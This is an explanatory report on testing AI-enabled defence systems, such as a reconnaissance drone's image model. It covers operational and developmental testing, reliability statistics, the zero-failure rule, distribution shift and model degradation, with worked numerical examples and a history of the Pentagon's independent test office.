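# Testing AI-enabled defence systems under operational degradation, and mission-based risk analysis

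## What it means to test a system that contains AI

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out what equipment can do, under which conditions, and where it fails. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this harder because a model that has learned from examples can do well on the images its testers chose and badly on those a unit encounters in the field.

A reconnaissance drone might carry an image model that finds nine out of ten vehicles in clear daylight but only four out of ten in blowing dust. A company commander has to decide whether to rely on the drone to watch a road tonight, with wind in the forecast. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), both former directors of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, ask a general form of the commander's question in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*: "what will actually work in battle, and what won't?"

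### The model and the system

The image model is one component of the drone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for operational tests of AI, defines an AI model as a component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs. It defines an AI-enabled system as any hardware or software that runs wholly or partly on AI. For the commander, the system consists of the aircraft, the camera, the onboard computer, the radio link, the screen and the soldier who watches it.

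The model learned to recognise a truck from training data, in this case images that people had labelled "vehicle" or "no vehicle", rather than from a rule written by a programmer. Engineers call this supervised learning. The manual concentrates on this kind of AI and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). If few of the training images showed dust, the model had few examples from which to learn what a truck looks like through it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee report for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), calls it a certainty that fielded models will encounter conditions absent from their training data.

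Testers can run the model alone on stored images, or they can fly the drone. The whole system may perform worse or better than the model did alone. Engineers often compress a model to fit on a small onboard computer, which can change its outputs. The radio link may drop frames, and a tired operator may dismiss a correct alert. But an operator who notices a dust plume moving along the road may spot the truck that the model missed. In the manual, the Department of Defense requires testers to test the model inside the system but makes testing it by itself optional.

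### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing, done while engineers design and build a system, finds faults and checks the system and its parts against the specification. Operational testing has representative users operate the system under realistic conditions and threats to find out whether they can do the mission with it. In US law, the question is whether the system is fit "for use in combat by typical military users". The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, uses two terms from systems engineering for these kinds of testing. It equates developmental testing with verification (does the system meet its requirements?) and operational testing with validation (does it perform as intended?).

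Suppose the contract for the drone requires a model that finds 85 per cent of the vehicles in a set of daylight images, and the drone passes its developmental test. An infantry unit then flies it in a windy desert, against an opposing force that parks under nets, and finds fewer than half of the vehicles. Both results can be correct, because the contract's requirement covered daylight images and not the unit's task of watching a road. The Defense Science Board also found that years can pass between setting requirements and the final operational test, and that opponents improve in the meantime, so a system may meet a specification that is outdated.

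The US Air Force has traditionally run developmental tests before operational tests. An aircraft that fails the first goes back to the engineers, and one that passes both is cleared for fielding. The National Academies committee judged that this sequence had worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI, because a fielded model needs monitoring, retraining and new tests as conditions change.

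An operational test asks up to four questions:

- **Effectiveness:** can typical troops accomplish the mission with the system, in the environment where they will use it? For the drone, this means whether the unit learns of vehicles on the road in time to act.
- **Suitability:** can an ordinary unit operate, maintain and support the system? With AI, the Department of Defense also wants to know how much work the system can handle and whether its users can predict and interpret what it does. A drone that finds every truck but needs a contractor to restart it after each flight is effective and unsuitable.
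- **Survivability:** can the system withstand attack and carry on? For conventional equipment, testers often fire real or representative munitions at it. For AI they must add attacks on the data and the model, such as data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and evasion (deceiving the fielded model, for instance with a painted pattern on a truck's roof).
- **Lethality:** does a weapon do the intended damage to its target? A drone that only watches has no lethality to test. If the same model guided a missile, its misses in dust would count here.

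Several American offices recur in the literature. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, a name for both the official and the office) sets policy for operational and live-fire tests and reports on them independently of the programmes that buy the weapons. It has had far fewer staff since a reorganisation that began in May 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The developmental test office (formally Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments) oversees developmental testing under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance on testing AI and helps develop common tools for it. The CDAO now answers to the same Under Secretary and is being restructured, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles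 to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Each military service has its own test centres for developmental work and an operational test agency that runs operational tests under DOT&E's oversight.

The department that oversees all of them now also calls itself the Department of War. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* explains that the Trump administration introduced the name. The manuals and guidebooks from 2024 and 2025 use the older name, Department of Defense.

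### Robustness, reliability and resilience

Testers use the term quality attribute for a property that describes how well a system performs its function. Security is one. Three others sound alike and need separate definitions:

- **Robustness** is the degree to which performance holds when inputs or conditions change.
- **Reliability** is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated time or task under stated conditions.
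- **Resilience** is the ability to resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a disturbance that threatens a mission function.

The drone can be reliable without being robust. Suppose it flies 100 patrols in clear daylight and completes 98 of them without a crash, a frozen screen or a drop in detection below the required level. Its estimated reliability for that task, under those conditions, is 98 per cent. That estimate still holds if dust later makes the model lose more than half of its detections, because it applies only to patrols in clear daylight. The drone can also be unreliable even though its detection is robust, for example if the model finds nine vehicles in ten in any weather but runs on a computer that shuts down on every third patrol.

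Resilience depends on what the system does after something goes wrong. A drone with the same model, which fails in dust, could carry an image-quality check that alerts the operator, hands the search to a person or a radar, and returns it to the model when the air clears. The model would be no more robust, but the road would stay under watch. A drone with a better model but no such fallback may fail its whole patrol because of one cracked lens.

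Official usage is looser than these definitions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that some technical communities use "robustness" to mean insensitivity to small changes in input, while others use it to mean acceptable worst-case performance. A model can have either property alone. One model might lose only a little performance with each small increase in dust, yet find nothing in the thickest cloud. Another might never find fewer than seven vehicles in ten, even though its answers change from one frame to the next. From a mission perspective, the Department of Defense calls a design robust to the extent that it avoids unacceptable performance across the whole mission context. A tester who reports on robustness therefore needs to state which conditions changed and whether the figure is an average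 or a worst case.

The manual's glossary definition of "reliable" covers consistent and accurate outputs, the ability to withstand errors, and quick recovery from interruptions, although recovery is part of resilience. A programme could therefore present quick restarts as evidence of reliability, when the commander wants to know how often the system stops.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

For each image, the model either reports a vehicle or does not, and it is either right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented for illustration and cover 1,000 images in clear daylight and 1,000 in dust. In each set, 50 images contain a vehicle.

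| | Clear daylight | Dust |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (vehicle present, model reports it) | 45 | 20 |
| False negatives (vehicle present, model misses it) | 5 | 30 |
| False positives (no vehicle, model reports one) | 5 | 5 |
| True negatives (no vehicle, model reports none) | 945 | 945 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| Precision | 90% | 80% |
| Recall | 90% | 40% |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct (the sum of true positives and true negatives, divided by the total). Precision is the share of the model's reports that are correct (true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false positives). Recall, which radar and sensor engineers call the probability of detection, is the share of real vehicles that the model finds (true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives).

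Dust lowers the model's recall by 50 percentage points but its accuracy by only 2.5 points, because the 945 empty images it classifies correctly far outnumber the vehicles it misses. A model that never reported a vehicle would be 95 per cent accurate on either set. The Department of Defense makes the same point in the guidebook with the example of a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack", which is almost perfectly accurate but useless.

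Two entries in the official glossaries need correction. The manual's entry for recall divides "correctly identified cases" by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Taken literally, this phrase includes true negatives, which would make recall in clear daylight 990 divided by 50, or 1,980 per cent. The numerator should include only true positives.

The guidebook's other error is in its glossary definition of the receiver-operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Many models give each image a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which the score counts as a detection. With a lower threshold, the model finds more vehicles but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of empty images that trigger an alarm. The main text describes the curve correctly, but the glossary replaces recall with the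 false negative rate. Because the false negative rate is one minus recall, this turns the curve upside down, and a reader who expects the usual plot would mistake a good model for a bad one.

### Operating envelope and operational degradation

Operational degradation is a loss of quality attributes in use, whether caused by the environment, wear, data, an update, lost resources or an opponent. In the table, it appears as the fall in recall from 90 to 40 per cent. To measure it, testers need a baseline and a record of the conditions in which the baseline holds.

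The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which evidence supports a system's stated performance. For an aircraft, engineers can describe it with limits on altitude, speed and weather. Inside those limits behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers can use physics to predict exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. For most machine learning, the Department of Defense writes in the guidebook, no theory predicts where such abrupt changes will occur. Small changes in input can produce large changes in output, and pockets of poor performance can occur in the middle of the range as well as at its edges. The drone's model might cope with thick dust at noon but fail in thin dust under a low sun. Testers therefore cannot assume that a system that performs well at two points in the range will perform well between them.

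The commander's plan for tonight falls outside the drone's envelope. Tests in daylight dust suggest that detection will be poor, and nobody has tested the model in the dark. The drone may still work, but the commander has no figure to rely on for night conditions.

### Why a score does not settle a mission question

Even a correct score on a good set of images leaves much of the commander's question unanswered, partly because a single figure averages over conditions. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 vehicles in a test set appear in clear air and 100 in dust. With the recall figures above, the model finds 850 of the 1,000, an overall recall of 85 per cent. That would satisfy the contract imagined earlier, but it does not match the model's recall in either clear air or dust. The Department of Defense advises developmental testers to characterise average and worst-case performance separately, and notes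 that the two may need different test methods.

A score also depends on how common vehicles were in the test set. In the table, one image in 20 contains a vehicle. On a quiet road it might be one in 200. If the model keeps its clear-weather recall and false positive rate, 10,000 images from that road yield 45 correct reports and about 52 false ones. Precision drops from 90 to about 46 per cent, so most of the alarms that reach the operator are false.

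Whether the model performs well enough also depends on how the unit uses its detections. If three trucks approach through dust and the model has a 40 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it has about a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one. That may be good enough to warn of a raid. Its chance of finding all three is about 6 per cent, which is far too low to declare the road clear for a convoy. The chance of a warning is probably below 78 per cent, because the trucks share the same dust cloud and the model is likely to miss them together.

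Developers can make a system worse by training its model towards the wrong score. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the hypothetical case of a chemical agent detector whose contract rewards a high probability of detection. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms multiply, possibly until troops can no longer use the detector. People who know the mission have to judge how many false alarms a unit will tolerate for each attack it detects, because developers cannot work this out by themselves. For operational tests of AI, the Department requires the test strategy to draw on a mission-based risk assessment, which starts from the mission and the losses its owners must prevent.

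## How reliability was tested before machine learning

American testers could measure reliability long before weapons used machine learning. They ran a fixed design many times under conditions close to those of combat, counted the failures and used the count to calculate its reliability. In the early 1980s, the calculations were less of a problem than the armed services, which often cut tests short or bought weapons that had done badly in them.

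### Why Congress created DOT&E

In *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, Conahan (1983) gave a Senate committee examples of weapons that the services had moved forward despite problems found in testing. He did so on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. In 1982, the Navy's operational testers found that the F/A-18 lacked range in its attack role and recommended against approving it for service. The Navy recommended full production that December anyway, because it believed it had corrected the problems or would do so. The Army went ahead with the M-1 tank, the Patriot missile and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun although tests had identified major problems.

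The Sergeant York also shows how little of this reached Congress. Connor (1984), another GAO official, described a durability and reliability test in which the Army planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles. The gun fired about 3,600 rounds, and its subsystems failed so often that it covered less than 300 miles. In its data sheet for Congress, the Army said only that there had been fewer events than planned.

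*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, says that the failures of the Sergeant York and of the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat with deadly results, led Congress to act. For the Sergeant York, this must mean its early troubles, because the Defense Secretary cancelled it in August 1985, two years after the law, when the Army had spent $1.8 billion (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion*, 1985).

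Reformers blamed inadequate testing on a conflict of interest. The Pentagon's head of testing reported to the under secretary responsible for developing the weapons. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983) quotes a congressional staffer who compared the department to students who "not only grade their own exams, but make them up as well". In his opening statement at the June 1983 hearing, Senator William Roth said that a weapon project "creates a momentum of its own" because contractors want to reach production and officials have staked their reputations on it (Acquisition Talk, *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested*, 2019).

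The Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent director of operational testing on 14 July 1983, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints a civilian without regard to political affiliation and with the Senate's consent, and must explain any removal to both Houses. The director approves the services' operational test plans. Before a weapon enters full-rate production, the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable. The director's independence secures an honest account of the tests, but the director has no veto and others decide whether to buy the weapon.

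DOT&E's early results were mixed. In 1985 its first director, John Krings, told a congressman that key trials of the Sergeant York had "significant" limits (Los Angeles Times, 1985). But GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), which examined six weapons, found that the office's oversight was methodologically inadequate and had minimal effect on major production decisions. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a later review of 13 weapons, found that the office had made thorough and realistic testing more likely. Service testers often called the extra tests unnecessary or unaffordable. In 1995 a House committee tried to abolish the office. Senator Pryor, who had helped write the 1983 law, argued for keeping the office in *Operational Test and Evaluation* (1995).

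### The zero-failure rule

An independent tester still has to decide how much testing is enough. Take the reconnaissance drone, and count a patrol as a success if the drone completes it without a failure. Let R be the reliability that the testers want to demonstrate and C the confidence they want in the result. If the true reliability is R and the patrols are independent, the probability of one success is R, of two in a row R × R, and of n in a row Rⁿ. The testers want a run so long that a drone no better than R would have a chance of at most 1 − C of producing it:

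Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln R ≤ ln(1 − C). Because R is less than 1, ln R is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln R

Jose (2023) explains this rule as the "success run theorem". For R = 0.95 and C = 0.80, the right-hand side is −1.609 / −0.0513, or 31.4, so the testers need 32 patrols without a failure. For R = 0.99 and C = 0.90, it is −2.303 / −0.01005, or 229.1, so they need 230.

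| Reliability to demonstrate | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 161 | 230 | 299 |

Raising the required confidence from 80 to 95 per cent less than doubles the number of trials, but raising the required reliability from 95 to 99 per cent multiplies it by about five.

A drone with a reliability of 95 per cent or less would pass the 32-patrol test at most about 19 per cent of the time. This does not mean that a drone that passes has an 80 per cent probability of being good enough. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* calls the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer risk. The zero-failure rule controls only the consumer risk. A drone that is 99 per cent reliable, well above the requirement, would fail the 32-patrol test 28 per cent of the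 time.

Testers can lower the producer risk by allowing some failures and testing for longer. In a DOT&E example with the consumer risk held at 10 per cent, a test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and has a producer risk of 58 per cent. Allowing five failures lowers that risk to 32 per cent but lengthens the test to 18,550 miles. Bayesian methods can shorten such programmes by using data from earlier tests.

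For equipment that runs for hours at a time, testers often use the mean time between failures. DOT&E gives the example of a howitzer that must have a 75 per cent chance of completing an 18-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of completing a mission of length t is e^(−t/θ), where θ is the mean time between failures. The howitzer therefore needs a θ of 62.5 hours. The US Army Developmental Test Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 1-1-030 RAM-D and ILS Analysis* (2008) sets the minimum test length for 90 per cent confidence at 2.3 times the required mean if there are no failures, or 4.0 times if there is one. For the howitzer, that is about 144 hours with no failures or 250 hours with one.

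A popular shortcut for showing with 80 per cent confidence that a system is reliable enough is to run it for three times the required mean interval between failures and allow at most one failure. STAT T&E COE (2013), a centre that advises defence testers on statistics, warns that this test fails acceptable systems. A howitzer whose mean interval is twice the requirement would fail about 44 per cent of the time.

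### What happens with ten conditions

A reliability figure, like a recall score, averages over whatever conditions the testers flew in. A drone that always succeeds in nine of ten equally common kinds of weather, but fails on half its patrols in the tenth, is still 95 per cent reliable overall.

To demonstrate 95 per cent reliability with 80 per cent confidence in each of the ten conditions separately, the testers need 32 patrols per condition, or 320 in all. For 99 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence, the total rises to 2,300. The producer risk also grows, because a drone that is 99 per cent reliable in every condition has only about a 4 per cent chance of completing all 320 patrols without a failure.

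### Design of experiments

Testers who cannot run hundreds of trials can instead estimate how much each condition changes performance, which takes fewer trials. In design of experiments, a factor is a condition that testers vary on purpose, and its levels are the settings they choose. Three factors with two levels each make eight combinations. The invented example below uses four of them, with 20 vehicles to find on each flight.

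| Flight | Light | Air | Distance | Vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noon | Clear | 1 km | 18 |
| 2 | Dusk | Dust | 1 km | 8 |
| 3 | Dusk | Clear | 3 km | 12 |
| 4 | Noon | Dust | 3 km | 6 |

The two dusty flights average 7 vehicles and the two clear ones average 15, so dust lowers the average by 8. The effects of light and distance cancel out because each pair has one flight at each level of both. By the same calculation, dusk lowers the average by 2 and the longer distance lowers it by 4. Every estimate uses all four flights, whereas a tester who changed one factor at a time would use only two flights for each.

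Using so few flights works only if the effects of the factors add up. Suppose the drone does especially badly at dusk and long distance together, and finds only 6 vehicles on flight 3. The average for clear air drops to 12, and dust appears to reduce the count by 5 vehicles instead of 8. Statisticians call such a joint effect an interaction. Larger designs can separate interactions between pairs of factors. With five two-level factors, for example, 16 well-chosen flights out of the 32 possible are enough if no three factors interact. Even then, the testers have only estimated average effects and have not demonstrated 95 per cent reliability in any one condition.

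The equipment can also be a factor. When the Army tested the Longbow version of the Apache helicopter, DOT&E insisted that a company with the older version take part in the same exercises. GAO's 1997 review reports 300 instances of lethality and none of friendly fire for the new version, compared with 75 and 34 for the old. Without the older helicopters, the testers could not have separated the improvement from the difficulty of the exercise.

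### Reliability growth

Developmental testers expect early versions to fail. In reliability growth, they run the system, find the cause of each failure, fix it and run the system again. Suppose the drone fails ten times in its first 200 flight hours, a mean of 20 hours between failures. Five failures come from an overheating computer, three from a loose connector and two from causes that nobody can reproduce. Engineers add a heat sink that should prevent four out of five overheating failures, and a locking connector that should prevent all the connector failures. They can then expect about three failures in the next 200 hours, or one every 67 hours, though this remains a projection until testers confirm it by flying those hours.

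If the drone does fail three times, it averages one failure every 31 hours over all 400 hours, which is not the failure rate of either version. DOT&E therefore warns against simply pooling data from different tests, and the Army procedure requires a list of modifications that shows when in the test each item received them.

Rare faults take longer to appear. The *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing Part 2* (2013), from the Pentagon information centre CSIAC, presents a reliability growth model that also estimates what share of the correctable failure modes (distinct ways of failing) has appeared so far. In its example, testers on an Army programme recorded 163 of these modes.

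### Which assumptions a learned model breaks

These methods assume a fixed configuration, independent trials, known failure modes, and test conditions sampled from those the system will meet in use. Learned models do not always violate all of these assumptions.

A learned model satisfies the assumption of a fixed configuration until someone changes it. Retraining violates that assumption more thoroughly than a new heat sink would, because it can adjust every numerical weight in the model at once. Retraining on extra images of dust, for example, might improve detection in dust but worsen it in snow. Engineers cannot reliably tell which of the 32 earlier successes still count, so the safe course is to restart the count from zero. For the same reason, a projection like the one for the heat sink is much harder to defend for a retrained model.

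Whether trials are independent depends on what testers count as a trial. A camera that films one truck for a few seconds produces dozens of nearly identical images, and a model that finds the truck in one will probably find it in the rest. If 32 correct answers come from one pass over one truck, they amount to roughly one trial, which supports a claim of 95 per cent reliability with only 5 per cent confidence. Testers can restore independence by counting separate patrols on different days, but this does not make drones in a fleet independent of each other if they all carry the same model, because a dust cloud that causes one to fail is likely to cause the others to fail too.

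The assumption that failure modes are known holds least well for machine learning. Testers can apply the zero-failure rule without a list of causes, but they need one to score failures and fix them. Under the Army procedure, they must check that the scoring document "completely and precisely defines" the failures that could occur. CSIAC, in a webinar description, calls the failure modes of traditional systems "generally well-understood" and lists problems with model robustness, data, adversarial attacks and human-machine teaming as less understood modes for AI. When a model misses a truck, there is no broken part to inspect. The failure is also harder to detect than a howitzer stopping, which its crew would notice, because someone else must have recorded that the truck was there.

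Any system has to be tested under the conditions in which it will be used. The Army procedure requires testers to spend the same percentage of the test in each environment as the mission profile specifies. Smith and Allensworth (2019), in *Quantifying System Resilience Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment Techniques*, state that past data predict the future only as far as the conditions that produced them still apply. These conditions are harder to match for a learned model because its answers can depend on details that no mission profile lists, such as the angle of the sun or the colour of the soil, and testers mostly have no theory for predicting which of these details matter. Field evidence is needed to show how often fielded models meet such differences.

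Testers of software and electronic warfare faced most of these problems decades before testers of AI did. A software patch also changes the configuration, and every copy of a program contains the same bug. In electronic warfare, representative conditions were already hard to define, because the opponent chooses the jamming and keeps its equipment secret. According to Conahan, American simulators in 1981 covered 61 per cent of the potential enemy's surface-to-air missile radars, 14 per cent of its ground-based jammers and none of its airborne jammers. The Air Force fielded new avionics for the B-52 bomber without assurance that they would work against the threat, partly because too few simulators were available and some of those malfunctioned. The Defense Science Board lists both software-intensive weapons and AI among the systems that are hard to test when testing is tied to a single purchase,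 and it recommends continuous testing for both.

The reply is convincing on changing configurations, shared faults and unrepresentative conditions, but less so on diagnosis. When engineers find a bug in ordinary software, they can usually read the code, work out which inputs trigger it and check what else a patch will affect. They can rarely do this with a learned model, so they have to find the conditions in which it performs poorly largely by trial. Each condition that needs its own demonstration adds another 32 patrols.

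## How AI systems lose robustness and reliability in the field

Testers cannot run 32 patrols for every condition that might matter, so they need to know what usually makes a learned model perform worse and whether anyone would notice. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' report for the Department of the Air Force, calls the general problem "AI corruption", defined as a deliberate or unintentional manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software that lowers the quality attributes of an AI component. The committee counts heavy rain, fog and hardware faults among the causes, though "manipulation" does not describe rain well. Operational degradation also includes cases that this definition leaves out, in which nothing acts on the system but the world around it changes.

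### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained or tested on. A medical review, *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes changes in the inputs, changes in how often each answer occurs, and changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

When inputs change (covariate shift), the drone sees different images from those in its training data, but the correct answer for any given image stays the same. This can happen when a unit moves from green farmland to red desert. A truck on red soil is still a truck, but the model has had no training examples from that terrain. The committee gives the example of a model that has no training data from below-freezing weather and so will not be accurate in the cold. This kind of shift reduces robustness.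 The operator can see that the soil is red, but not whether its colour affects the model's answers.

Class frequencies change (prior probability shift) when vehicles become rarer or more common but vehicles and empty roads look the same as before. This affects precision, as the earlier example of a quiet road showed, and it also makes the model's confidence figures wrong. Suppose the model gives an image an 80 per cent chance of containing a vehicle, and that this figure is accurate where one image in 20 contains one. The odds of a vehicle were 1 to 19 before the model processed the image and 4 to 1 afterwards, a 76-fold increase. On a road where one image in 200 contains a vehicle, the odds start at 1 to 199, and the same increase raises them to 76 to 199, a probability of 28 per cent. The model still outputs 80 per cent because its training data had the old frequencies.

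Operators tend to notice when vehicles become less common, because they check the alarms and find nothing. An increase is harder to notice because missed vehicles trigger no alerts. If vehicles become four times as common and recall stays the same, the model misses four times as many.

Concept drift occurs when the correct answer for the same image changes. In the review's example, a hospital revises its rules about which signs on a scan indicate disease. A military equivalent would be an opponent starting to move troops in white pick-up trucks while a model is sorting vehicles into military and civilian. The label "civilian" would then often be wrong for a white pick-up, though it was correct a week earlier. A check on image quality would find no problem because the pixels have not changed, so the unit has to learn from another source what the pick-ups carry.

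### How little has to change

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured how much accuracy models lose on new test images collected in nearly the same way as the old ones. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. The team repeated the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They took images from the same website, Flickr, with similar upload dates, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. They also built a new test set of 2,000 images in the same way for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures.

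Every model did worse on the new images, losing 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of the best ImageNet model fell from 83 to 72 per cent.

The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models recovered almost all of their original accuracy. Chance cannot explain a loss of this size, because the random error with 10,000 images is only about one point either way. The loss also does not appear to come from developers repeatedly tuning their models to the original test images over the years. If it did, later models, which had been tuned more, should have gained little on the new set, but each additional point of accuracy on the original ImageNet set went with about 1.1 points on the new one.

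The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the old test set remained useful for choosing between them, but it poorly predicted how well the chosen model would do, even on photographs from the same website. A contractor and a government tester who each collect daylight images of trucks could therefore get accuracy figures ten points apart without either making a mistake, because one of them kept more of the difficult images.

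### Weather, dirt and worn sensors

Dust and fog scatter light between a camera and the truck it is meant to detect. Low light adds noise to the image, vibration blurs it, and frost or mud covers part of the lens. These effects can remove the truck from the image altogether (aleatoric uncertainty). Retraining will not help in that case, and the unit needs another sensor or a closer look. If a person would still recognise the truck but the model misses it (epistemic uncertainty), more training images may help.

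Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used software to damage ImageNet photographs in 15 ways. The damage included sensor noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness, and artefacts of heavy image compression. Each type had five levels of severity, which made 75 damaged versions of every photograph. The researchers then used these versions to test networks trained only on clean images.

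They needed a score that allowed for some kinds of damage being harder than others. For each type c, they added up a network's error rates E at the five severities s and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

corruption error for c = (E₁,c + … + E₅,c) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The average over all 15 types, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. A value of 76.7 means that, averaged over the types of damage, the network makes about 77 errors for every 100 of AlexNet's, not that it is wrong on 76.7 per cent of damaged images. A second version of the score first subtracts each network's errors on clean images, so it measures only the loss the damage causes.

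| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error (AlexNet = 100) | Loss due to damage alone (AlexNet = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

On clean photographs ResNet-50 makes 55 per cent as many errors as AlexNet, but on damaged ones it makes about 77 per cent as many. Damage raises its error rate by slightly more than it raises the older network's. Several years of progress on clean images had thus brought almost no progress in robustness as such. The two ResNeXt networks did better, and the larger one was more robust than the smaller. Hendrycks and Dietterich also obtained smaller gains by evening out the contrast of images before processing, and by training on versions of the photographs in artificial painting styles. Training on the expected damage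 is a less general remedy. In earlier work they cite, networks trained on one kind of blur did not cope with others.

Even changes too slight to count as damage affected the labels. ResNet-18, a smaller network, changed its top label 15.6 per cent of the time when an object grew slightly from one frame to the next, as a truck would in video from a drone flying towards it.

The networks in both ImageNet studies date from 2018 or earlier, and their test images were ordinary web photographs, some with simulated weather. The results explain how image models fail and show that newer designs reduced the loss, but they do not provide a figure for a current model on aerial, infrared or maritime images. Simulated weather on web photographs cannot reproduce some failures of other sensors. An infrared camera, for instance, works well in darkness but may not distinguish a parked truck from the road around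 dusk, when the two can have nearly the same temperature.

People in the field usually notice bad weather, but wear and dirt are less obvious. The committee warns that a little extra sensor noise, invisible to the human eye, can cause a model to make errors.

### Drift and ageing models

Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after fielding. It can happen because crops grow, roads change, opponents buy new trucks, or sand scratches the camera lens. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, also lists failing actuators and material fatigue as causes. If a camera mount worked loose, for example, the model would receive images of trucks from angles that its training images hardly covered.

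A slow loss of performance is hard to see in one day's results. If the drone's recall fell by half a percentage point a week, it would drop from 90 to 70 per cent in 40 weeks. A unit that encounters a few dozen vehicles a week could not tell one week's fall from chance variation.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how models' errors change as time passes after training. They paired four standard types of model, from a simple linear regression to a small neural network, with 32 sets of dated records. The models predicted the weather in Basel, delays at hospital clinics, late departures at American airports, and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained the model on one year of data ending on a random date, then tested it on data from a random number of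 days later. They divided the later error by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 meant that the mean squared error had doubled.

The team observed degradation in 91 per cent of cases, a figure that is often quoted. Each case is a combination of a model and a dataset, so the figure is not a share of the AI systems in use. The paper sets no minimum degradation for a case to count, so a slight decline may count as much as a collapse. None of the models processed images and none of the data were military. However, the selection favoured the models, because the team kept only combinations with good initial predictions and excluded data with sudden jumps.

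How the models aged is more useful to a tester than the headline result. Some lost accuracy gradually. One neural network predicted well for about a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a linear model on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases the median error hardly changed but the spread of errors grew, which a tester tracking only the median would have missed. Accuracy also varied with the season, so a drone that passes its tests in June two years running could still perform badly every winter. This variation was larger for a network trained on three months of weather data than for one trained on a full year.

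A model that nobody retrains is a fixed calculation, so its expected error can rise only if the inputs, or their relation to the correct answers, have changed. Vela and colleagues go too far in arguing that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which changes in the data can trigger but not fully explain. They screened out visible jumps in the quantity that the models predicted, but subtler changes could remain. Their comparison of two models on the same data does support the narrower conclusion that an operator cannot infer from the amount of drift alone how much performance the system has lost. Drift detection therefore has to cover more than the inputs.

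### Less bandwidth, power and computing

A fielded model can lose resources that it had in the laboratory. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a German white paper on software in military equipment, points out that such a system is correct only if it is also on time. If a drone's detection takes two minutes to cross a congested radio link, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour will have moved two kilometres before the detection arrives. The drone may also have to compress its images more heavily to send them over the link. Compression and pixelation were among the types of image damage that raised error rates in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests.

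Low power can harm the mission without making the model any worse. For example, the drone might fly along the road at 20 metres a second, with each image covering 100 metres of it. If the onboard computer saves battery by processing only one image every ten seconds, the drone travels 200 metres between processed images, so the model processes images of only half the road. Its recall on those images is unchanged, but the patrol misses every truck parked on the other half. The operator may not notice the skipped images, because the video can look smooth even when the model processes only a fraction of it.

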